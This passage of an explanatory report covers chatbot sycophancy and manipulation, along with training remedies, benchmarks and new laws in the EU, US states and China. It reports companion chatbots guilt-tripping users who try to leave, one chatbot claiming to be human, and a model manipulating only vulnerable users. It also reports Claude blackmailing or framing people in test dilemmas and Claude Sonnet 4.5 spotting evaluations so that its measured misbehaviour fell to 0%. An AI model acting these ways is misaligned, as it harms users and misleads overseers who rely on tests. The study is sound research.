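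Strictly speaking, only the root-level rules are behavioural limits. When OpenAI introduced this structure in February 2025, it wrote that most of the Spec consisted of guidelines that users and developers could override. A guideline against heavy praise would be a weak protection, because the model could stop following it as soon as a user seemed to enjoy the praise, even if nobody had asked for more.

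There are good reasons for this flexibility. A novelist may want dialogue for a manipulative villain, and a student may want harsher criticism than most people would. Users who ask for these things know what they are getting. An operator's requests deserve more suspicion, because the operator may profit from longer conversations and the user can't see its instructions.

Anthropic's constitution limits what an operator may adjust. An operator can give Claude another name and personality, or confine it to certain topics. It can't direct Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or to manipulate users against their interests through tactics such as false urgency, threats or exploiting their emotions. On paper, this would stop a companion app from instructing Claude to make the pleas that De Freitas recorded. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models,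 and the company also has specialised models that don't fully fit it.

Neither company promises that its models obey all this. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### How training can reduce flattery

Models often learn sycophancy from training comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply. One remedy is for developers to write pairs of training conversations that separate agreement from accuracy. In one conversation, the user asks whether a revenue forecast adds up and mentions being proud of it. In the other, the user presents the same forecast and suspects a mistake. The arithmetic is identical, so the developer marks the same verdict as correct in both, and training doesn't reward the model for guessing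 what the user hopes to hear.

Choosing different people to make the comparisons may also help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable replies was about seven times larger in Anthropic's data than in the Community Alignment data. But better data are easiest to produce when someone can check the answer, and a question about a quarrel between sisters has no correct answer to check against.

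The developer can also change what the training rewards. As a simplified example, suppose a reply earns

reward = w × approval + (1 − w) × accuracy

where w is the weight on users' approval. A flattering reply to the faulty business plan scores 0.9 for approval and 0.2 for accuracy, while a candid one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.5, the candid reply wins by 0.75 to 0.55. If w is 0.8, the flattering reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. The order flips at w = 0.7, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns even though no one has decided to reward flattery. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update fits this pattern.

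Steering works on the model's internal activity while it writes, and can leave its training alone. Researchers record that activity, a long list of numbers, during many flattering replies and many candid ones, and take the difference:

flattery direction = average activity (flattering) − average activity (candid)

They then subtract some multiple of this direction as the model writes new replies. The method is quick to apply and to undo. However, the direction also includes any other difference between the two sets of replies. If the flattering replies were also warmer, subtracting the direction removes warmth too. Subtracting too much can also damage unrelated abilities.

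AI agents can already find good training methods by themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, one at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and tried to improve its benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues measured progress as

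share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

so a model that goes from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed 75% of the gap. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted misbehaviour and largely preserved general ability. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse.

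This is encouraging evidence that developers can reduce measured sycophancy with few resources if they want to. But doing so requires a benchmark that measures the right thing, and Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers have already characterised well.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest tests have an answer key. A researcher asks a factual question, notes a correct answer, and then objects that the answer is wrong:

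sycophancy rate = correct answers abandoned after the objection ÷ correct answers at the start

This misses flattery about someone's conduct or character. Myra Cheng and colleagues designed the benchmark *ELEPHANT* (2025) to capture such flattery, which they call social sycophancy. It measures how far a model protects the user's self-image, for example by validating their feelings, avoiding direct criticism or accepting a doubtful assumption in their question. Across 11 models, the replies did this 45 percentage points more often than human replies, both for general requests for advice and for posts in which the user had clearly behaved badly.

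One test in *ELEPHANT* does not require comparing models with humans. It presents the same conflict from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. At least one of those replies must be mistaken, regardless of how much sympathy a chatbot should show. The models date from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the method is still good.

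Other tests check whether models follow their developers' own published rules of behaviour. *SpecEval* audited 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba by turning the rules into test prompts and using models to judge the replies. It found systematic departures from the rules, with compliance shortfalls of up to 20%.

Good scores can also mean that a model has detected the test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the misbehaviour rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to the talk transcript *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team steered the model's internal activity against this test awareness to help with the pre-release audit. The same problem could affect tests of flattery, particularly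 those that reuse well-known internet posts.

### What short tests miss

Many benchmarks grade one reply at a time, but a companion's user may read hundreds in a week. If each reply had the same independent chance p of being seriously flattering, the chance of at least one in n replies would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, a rate that would look respectable on a benchmark, a user who reads 100 independent replies has an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure. Replies in a real conversation are not independent, because earlier praise stays in the text that the model continues from, and the user's next message may build on it. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* warns of feedback loops in which a long conversation keeps validating the user's views, despite a developer's written rules.

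An average score also doesn't show which users receive the bad replies. A model like Williams and Carroll's, which manipulated only the vulnerable 2% of users, could get an excellent score on a test that picks its imaginary users at random.

Audits over several turns come closer to ordinary use. Anthropic names Petri, an automated auditing tool, among those that measure sycophancy. One model plays the user over several turns, and another grades the transcript. This can reveal a chatbot that resists pressure from the user twice and gives in the third time. But a simulated user has no relationships or savings at risk, so researchers still need human experiments, such as the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, to find out what flattery does to people.

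### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

No developer can train a model on every conversation it will have, so a limit is only useful if it carries over to situations that the training left out. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with a different kind of misbehaviour. They tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach a goal. They compared several kinds of extra training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

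| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About zero |

The training on advice worked best, although it resembled the tests least and used about a tenth as much text as the first set of examples. It also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores without comparable gains elsewhere, which is risky because it hides a problem that still exists.

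The written rules accounted for part of the effect. Claude drafted the advice, compared it with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later training by reward. Similarly, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which set of rules they had first learned about from documents.

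These results suggest that a developer should teach a model why manipulation is wrong, and not only show it examples of polite goodbyes. But none of the dilemmas in the table tested flattery, which may be harder to remove because human raters often reward agreement and hardly ever reward blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards, and a reward for approval is flawed. When they selected training examples with Anthropic's preference model, the results were worse than with a simple check that the AI had behaved well, probably because the preference model's scores were unreliable for such situations.

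Seven months later, Lindsey was less hopeful, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training has narrow effects. But Lindsey's remark includes character training, the broad kind that was supposed to do better. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the training working, so the admission deserves some weight. A model that has learned not to plead when a user logs off might still plead when the user cancels a subscription, or sulk when they mention a new girlfriend, so the developer has to test each case.

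Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of the training was partly tied to the Claude character. This matters for companion apps, which give the model another name and a life story. Gausen and colleagues also found that a simple persona made models less likely to admit to being AI. These studies did not measure whether a persona weakens rules against flattering users or making them feel guilty, but it may well do so. If it does, the limits would be weakest where users are most attached.

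### Candour without coldness

A developer who wants a model to flatter less first has to define flattery. The same words can comfort a grieving user or praise a bad spreadsheet, and people who compare whole replies may reward both. Measures of a model's general manner don't separate the two. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and placed Claude's replies on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Such a scale can show that a new model is warmer than the last one, but not whether it flatters more, because a warm reply may still contain an honest verdict.

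It is better to grade a reply's tone and verdict separately. "I can see how much work went into this, and row 12 counts the rent twice" does well on both. Researchers can also change what the user hopes to hear while keeping the facts constant, and check that the verdict on row 12 stays the same even if the tone varies.

Comfort is harder to judge. Someone whose dog died of a treatable illness may ask whether they could have saved it. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude choose which facts to emphasise and frame them compassionately, as long as it does not deceive. That seems humane, but a selection of true facts can mislead, as with the user who hears only the reasons to leave a job. This freedom is safest when the user has no decision that depends on the answer.

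Training against flattery can also go too far and make a model dispute claims that are right. In an invented example, users make 1,000 claims, of which 700 are right and 300 wrong. At first the model accepts 40% of the wrong claims and disputes 2% of the right ones, which makes 120 + 14 = 134 mistakes. After training, it accepts only 10% of the wrong claims but disputes 15% of the right ones, which makes 30 + 105 = 135 mistakes. A test containing only wrong claims would show mistakes falling from 120 to 30, but would not detect the increase in right claims disputed. The remedy is to include claims that deserve agreement in the test, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

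Some loss of popularity may be unavoidable. People liked Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot less, although it was more accurate. It was instructed to be objective, which is a crude way to change a model's manner. Better training could probably produce a candid chatbot that people like more, but it would still have to tell them things they don't want to hear.

### Who pays for candour, and who keeps the rules

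A company that reduces flattery may lose users to one that doesn't. A developer can still remove the worst of it with little risk of losing users, because participants in two of the 2026 experiments liked extra sycophancy no better than the ordinary amount. Businesses that use a model to check contracts or code also have reason to pay for one that contradicts them. The ordinary amount of flattery is harder to give up, because more than half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose to continue with the flattering chatbot, and a company that compares two versions by how often people return will see that preference in its figures.

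A developer's rules also apply only to its own models. An operator who wants a companion that pleads can look for a more permissive supplier, or download a model with open weights and retrain it. Flourish, the wellness app that never pleaded in the Harvard audit, shows that a company can choose restraint, and PolyBuzz could do the same.

The remaining difficulty is that one company writes the rules, trains the model, grades the results and decides when to change the rules. OpenAI's October revision suggests how freely it can change them. The revision moved a rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from root level to user level, so users can now override it. It also retired most of the detailed guidance on style, which is now supposed to follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted guidance included principles such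 as loving humanity, which are not matters of style. Neither change is an obvious loss for users, and deferring to their taste respects their autonomy. But deferring to users on style could bring back flattery if the model treats praise as another user preference.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares Claude's constitution with the American one and raises the question of who outside Anthropic may help shape Claude's. Anthropic credits outside contributors, but being consulted does not give them a vote on amendments.

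The defence of this arrangement is that outsiders can use the published rules. Because the rules were public, Mowshowitz could list what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, and *SpecEval* could test whether models followed their developers' rules. A company that breaks a published rule also risks an accusation of deception like those in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI. It can reduce that risk by following the rule or by weakening it in the next version.

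## Do the newest laws regulate the user's choice or the chatbot's conduct?

A developer can't weaken a statute in the next version, as it can its own rules. Since 2024, legislators in Europe, China and the United States have written many laws about how AI systems may treat the people who talk to them. Some restrict what the chatbot does regardless of what the user has agreed to, while others require a notice or a switch and leave the decision to the user.

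Current laws use four main tools, and many combine several of them.

- Disclosure: the company tells users something, such as that the speaker is an AI, and they decide what to do about it.
- A user setting: the company must provide a switch, which protects only the people who use it if the feature is on by default.
- Reasonable care: the company must take sensible precautions against a harm, but it doesn't necessarily break the law if they fail.
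- A ban on conduct: the company may not let the chatbot behave in a certain way. This is a behavioural limit set by law.

| Provision | Main tool | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5: no manipulative AI that does significant harm | Ban on conduct | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: people must know they are talking to an AI | Disclosure | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
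| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10: no manipulative interfaces | Ban on conduct | Proposed 11 November 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 17: an off switch for addictive features | User setting | Proposed 11 November 2026 |
| California SB 243: AI labels, break reminders, suicide protocol | Disclosure, with some duties of care | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119: risk assessments and independent audits | Reasonable care | Signed September 2026 |
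| Connecticut SB 5: no companion chatbot for minors if certain harms are foreseeable | Between reasonable care and a ban | Takes effect in 2027 |
| New York S9051B: twelve features barred for minors and for users of unchecked age | Ban on conduct | Signed 28 October 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Two of the practices banned by Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

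To win a case under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system used one of the listed techniques.
2. The technique materially distorted someone's behaviour, or was meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This caused somebody significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

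A case against the companion chatbot that tells a cancelling customer it will be all alone would probably fail. If the operator wrote the plea into the system prompt, the technique is deliberately manipulative, and a customer who stays out of guilt has made a decision they would not otherwise have made. But the customer has lost only the price of a monthly plan, which is unlikely to count as significant harm. A case against a chatbot that talked someone out of taking heart medication would be much stronger.

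Legal scholars criticised the harm requirement while the Act was still a draft, because EU consumer law has long forbidden practices that distort people's decisions, whether or not serious harm follows. The AI Act therefore requires more proof for a technology that may be better at manipulation. Its preamble partly addresses this criticism by stating that harm can build up over time and that a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone intended it. But someone still has to prove how much of the harm came from the chatbot, and a person whose judgement has slowly deteriorated rarely has a record of that.

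Article 5 is also hard to apply to sycophancy. When training on users' approval makes a model flatter people, the company can argue that the flattery was not "purposefully" manipulative because nobody chose a manipulative technique. A regulator could reply that the Act covers systems whose effect is to distort behaviour, even if that was not their objective. But even if the distortion need not be intended, the technique arguably still has to be one that Article 5 covers.

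Consent plays almost no part in this ban. The preamble mentions it only for lawful medical practices such as psychological treatment, where the therapist must meet medical standards even when the patient has given explicit consent.

Article 50, by contrast, relies on disclosure. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew this without a label. The duty therefore probably does little to weaken a chatbot's influence, though it matters more when a character claims to be human.

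### The Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulative design

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would cover manipulation whether or not it causes significant harm. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law against unfair selling, with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The Commission notes that the directive predates the "attention economy", in which companies profit from the time people spend on a service.

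Article 10 would forbid companies to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which covers only online platforms. Article 10 would apply to every company with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A private conversation with a chatbot would therefore no longer fall outside the rule just because it doesn't take place on an online platform.

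It is less certain that an "interface" includes sentences written by a model, because a company could argue that the word means buttons and menus. But Article 10 also covers how a company operates its interface, and an operator that instructs a model to plead with departing users is arguably operating the chat window manipulatively. It would be harder to apply the rule to a plea that emerged from training.

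*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects. In the goodbye experiment described by De Freitas, people stayed longer after a chatbot's manipulative reply but didn't buy anything. If staying is a transactional decision, a regulator could object to such a reply before the user spends any money.

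Companies would also face a blacklist of ten designs that are unfair in all circumstances, so regulators wouldn't have to prove the damage case by case. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site about a leaked draft, lists them. Most are familiar from shopping websites, such as pre-ticked extras and false claims about low stock. Two could easily occur in a conversation:

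- repeatedly asking people to change a decision they have already made
- presenting refusal as the wrong choice

The ban on repeated requests would address the earlier example of a chatbot that suggested a feature every month until most of its users had it on. Article 29 would also help because, as Sibony and colleagues note, it forbids any conduct that undermines compliance with the new rules, including through interface design. A European chatbot that kept talking its users out of a protective setting might therefore break both rules, whereas American banks could legally talk customers out of a protective default.

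The Commission could add designs to the blacklist without a new law. That would help with chatbots, whose tactics can change with each model. However, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over how much of the law the Commission may extend by itself.

The protection of vulnerable people is more contested. Under the proposal, a regulator could assess a practice by its effect on someone whose judgement is impaired by disability, age, credulity, or a sufficiently grave misfortune or circumstance. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the threshold is too high. She argues that tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure.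 A recent bereavement would probably be grave enough under this wording, but ordinary loneliness, a common reason for using a companion chatbot, might not be.

### An off switch for addictive features

Article 10 bans manipulative interfaces, but the proposal is less strict about addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. It now appears in two, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's online safety that the Commission published in September.

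Article 17 would require companies to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Because foreseeability is enough, a company couldn't escape the duty by showing that it never intended the effect. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that the features include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app every day and certain AI interactions. Eastmoney reports that, in the leaked draft, these were interactions in which an AI simulates a personal relationship to keep someone engaged.

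Autoplay is easy to switch off because it is a separate piece of software and the video still plays without it, but a simulated relationship runs through everything the chatbot writes. To let users switch the relationship off, the company would have to train a model that can stop professing affection and pleading while remaining useful, and test that it does so in long conversations. Offering this choice would therefore require the same training and testing as limiting the chatbot's behaviour for everyone, but the limit would apply only to users who ask for it.

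People who open a companion app because they want a companion have little reason to look for a switch that removes it, so few may ask to turn it off. The heaviest users are probably the least likely to do so, like the heavy overdrafters who opted back into bank fees. An off switch would be more useful to people who use a general assistant for work and are irritated when it acts like a friend, but they weren't at much risk to begin with.

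### Why the features stay on by default

In early 2025, Commission officials were considering stricter options, including disabling addictive features by default, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) also called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission examined such a default for all users in its impact assessment and rejected it, partly because it might disrupt business models and spoil the experience for consumers.

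Disruption to business models is a cost of the rule, but also a sign that it would work, because a company loses money only if people leave the feature off. The consumer's experience is a better argument against the rule, because plenty of adults like autoplay and would find it a nuisance to switch it on in every app. Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer protection commissioner, presented the whole proposal as "more choice and control for consumers", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

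But an opt-in rule also gives people a choice. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure leaves out respondents who opposed any action, and people who answer EU consultations are not typical consumers, so it is weak evidence of what the public wants. Still, it weakens the claim that turning these features off by default would obviously be bad for users.

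Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch with cookie banners. In her account, companies made a sound legal protection hard to use, and people's frustration then became an argument against privacy law itself. She expects confusing controls for addictive features to frustrate people in the same way, until someone proposes weakening the rules in the name of simplification.

The comparison with cookie banners is fair about incentives, since the company that profits from a feature would again design the screen for refusing it. But a cookie banner interrupts everyone, while an off switch can sit in a menu, so the more likely failure is that people never see it. The proposal's blacklist also forbids making refusal deliberately complicated, whereas cookie banners spread for years before regulators punished the worst designs. Article 17 would probably produce a switch that works reasonably well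 but that few people use.

Patrick Grady, head of European tech policy at the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the category of addictive features has no scientific basis (ITIF, 2026). He argues that nobody can diagnose social media addiction and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause it. He adds that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use defines an addictive feature, books and television might qualify as well.

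This is a good reason to drop the word "addictive", and would be a serious problem for a law that punished companies for making people ill. But a switch is useful even to people without a disorder. Most of those who kept typing after the manipulative goodbyes were repeating that they wanted to leave, and they needed a chatbot that would stop.

The two articles also overlap. Article 17 could require a company to provide an off switch for a feature that is manipulative enough for Article 10 to forbid. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to make clear that offering a switch is no defence to a charge of manipulation. Otherwise, a company whose chatbot pleads with users might argue that they could have turned the pleading off, and the proposal would have given the company a new way to claim consent.

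The law could still change a good deal, and the German government objected in October to replacing the existing directive at all, according to Eastmoney. It would apply 12 months after entering into force and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission estimates that the package would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, and cost businesses €678 million a year in compliance.

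### Twelve American states

American states have moved faster, mainly to protect children. By September 2026, twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

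All twelve require an AI disclosure and require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. The rule on suicidal thoughts regulates conduct, because the chatbot has to respond in a particular way whether or not the user wants it to. Washington also requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user, including adults, that it is human. That would cover the companion that told Phillips it was "fully flesh and blood".

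Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors. Companies typically have to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, rewards that prolong use, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from an adult. A company that trains its model to avoid these and tests it properly may comply even if the chatbot sometimes fails. That seems fair, because nobody can yet guarantee what a language model will write. But the main issue in any lawsuit will then be whether the company's measures were reasonable, and the company will know far more than the state about what it could have done.

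The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243 as focused on transparency and youth safety. When a provider knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. The company must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People who suffer an injury can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the attorney general. But nothing in these provisions stops a chatbot from flattering a teenager between reminders.

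In September 2026 California added SB 1119. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that developers must now assess the risks a chatbot poses to children, show what they did to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit of their compliance. An audit can examine conduct that a label can't, because the auditor can run long test conversations and ask for the company's internal results. It also means that someone other than the company evaluates the model. How much the audit helps will depend on whether auditors test for conduct such as flattery or mostly check that the company has produced a risk assessment.

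Connecticut's law forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, and its list of these is broader than other states' lists, according to Tobey and colleagues. The law's test is what the chatbot could do, whereas a reasonable-care rule lets a company defend itself by pointing to its precautions.

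Read literally, that standard is very hard for a language model to meet. Suppose a developer trains its chatbot not to encourage emotional dependence, but testing shows that it still does so in one of every 2,000 conversations. Even if the developer's precautions were excellent, it now knows that the chatbot is capable of the behaviour and can easily foresee a repetition. A court could soften the standard by requiring a realistic likelihood of the behaviour. Otherwise, a company that tests carefully could end up worse off than one that never tests, and the cautious response would be to exclude minors altogether.

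### New York's list of forbidden features

New York's earlier companion law was one of the two without special duties for minors. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which goes well beyond the other eleven states' laws. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features", most of which concern how a chatbot relates to its user.

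- The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel, deceive minors about being a machine, imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user or authority over them, or offer personal opinions and emotional appeals.
- It may not engage in "flattery or sycophancy", raise the user's emotions unprompted, or use health or other personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.
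- It may not encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help, promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, produce sexually explicit material, or put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails.
- The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

The law covers any generative AI that people can talk to and that adapts its replies during the conversation, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. It exempts internal business tools, and also systems used only for customer service, research or technical assistance if they can't respond on other topics. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

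Neither a minor nor a parent can waive these protections by consenting. The bill has no exception for parental consent, and it voids any contract term that would waive the company's liability or shift it to someone else.

Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The sponsors argue that companion chatbots have already contributed to tragedies, and that the emotional connection is as dangerous as any single harmful answer. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet for the bill, accordingly begins its list with features that simulate companionship.

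Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously, despite considerable opposition from technology and business groups. The sponsors' argument fits the evidence that labels do little for people who already know they are talking to software.

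### "I'm proud of you" and the peanut allergy

Two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, help show what New York's law does and does not regulate.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has gone from 60 to 85 in maths, and it replies, "I'm proud of you". Most people would find the reply harmless and rather kind, but it suggests that the chatbot has feelings, because pride is a human emotion. It may also imply a personal relationship, since people are usually proud of someone they have a connection with. The state wouldn't need to decide whether the reply counts as flattery.

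The chatbot could still write, "Going from 60 to 85 takes real work, and your practice on fractions helped." This tells the student more and makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings. The rule therefore allows encouragement but makes it less personal.

Whether that is a loss depends on how the personal version affects users over time. A single expression of pride doesn't bypass anyone's judgement, but companion characters in the apps that Rauh and colleagues recorded used sentences like this one to profess a bond with the user almost from the start. A rule against creating dependence would fit the harm better than a rule against claiming feelings, but the state would have to reconstruct months of conversation to prove a breach. New York chose the rule against claiming feelings, which is fairly easy to apply to each sentence, and accepted that it would catch harmless replies.

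The bill is harder to defend when the health information is a peanut allergy. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he is allergic to peanuts, then asks it for a snack recipe on Thursday. The allergy is information about his physical health from an earlier session, so the bill bars the chatbot from using it. The bill makes no exception for safety, or for a user who has asked the chatbot to remember. A chatbot that follows the rule literally could suggest a recipe containing peanuts.

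The bill restricts unprompted questions about emotions, not food, so the chatbot could avoid the danger by asking about allergies before it gives any recipe. But that puts the burden back on the child, who has to answer correctly each time.

The restriction on memory has a sensible purpose, since stored details can make a chatbot more flattering and better at influencing its user. But the bill limits information by its age and subject, while the allergy differs from a confession of loneliness mainly in what the chatbot would use it for. A better rule might forbid using personal information to prolong a conversation or win the user's affection, but allow using it to keep them safe or do what they asked. That rule would be harder to check from outside, because an investigator would need to work out why a model brought something up. The attorney general could perhaps deal with the worst cases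 through the regulations the bill authorises.

### How vague is too vague?

The bill bans flattery and sycophancy without defining either. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, leaving open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News).

Business groups had complained from the start that the bill was too broad. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version would cover homework tools, language-learning apps and aids for people with disabilities, none of which pose the dangers of a companion chatbot. The exemption for tools that can't respond on other topics would probably protect a narrow maths tutor, but it would not protect a general assistant that helps with homework and also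 talks about football.

A vague rule is risky for a company because of the possible penalties. In an invented example, a chatbot sends minors in New York a million replies a month, and one in 1,000 is flattering. If each of those 1,000 replies were a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be

1,000 × $25,000 = $25 million a month

The bill forbids companies to provide a design feature that generates flattering outputs, but its wording leaves room to dispute whether an occasional lapse counts. A company could argue that such a lapse by a model trained to be candid is a malfunction, not a feature. The state could answer that a feature counts as unsafe if it generates flattering output "at any point" in an interaction. The company's reading makes the rule close to a duty of reasonable care, while under the state's reading almost any chatbot would break it sooner or later.

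The attorney general could narrow the dispute by tying the rule to tests, such as the one in *ELEPHANT* that presents the same quarrel from each side. Regulations could limit how often a chatbot sides with both people, which would give companies a target and save courts from having to decide whether one compliment went too far. The test would miss flattery about a poem or someone's appearance, where there is no second side to present, but a partial limit can still be worth enforcing.

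Legislators can also ban one specific harmful act. China's internet regulator did this in its rules on human-like AI services, first published in draft in December 2025. The draft covered products that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. It required providers to offer an easy way out, and when a user asked to leave, by pressing a button or saying so, the service had to stop promptly without obstructing them. That rule would forbid the replies that companion apps gave to goodbyes in the Harvard audit, and an inspector could test it quickly. Other parts of the draft relied on notices, such as a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Some provisions were as broad as any in New York. They barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and from using "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions.

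### Free speech

American legislators have less room to regulate what a chatbot says than European and Chinese legislators do, because the First Amendment protects speech from government restriction. Courts are most suspicious of rules that depend on the content of the speech, and the state usually has to show that such a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A ban on flattery depends on content, since it lets a chatbot criticise a teenager's essay but not praise it more than it deserves.

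Protecting children is a compelling interest, but that isn't always enough to justify a law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies behind it didn't prove that the games made children aggressive. New York would face a similar question about its evidence. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are better evidence of cause and effect than correlations, but a ban on chatbots flattering children needs longer-term evidence about children.

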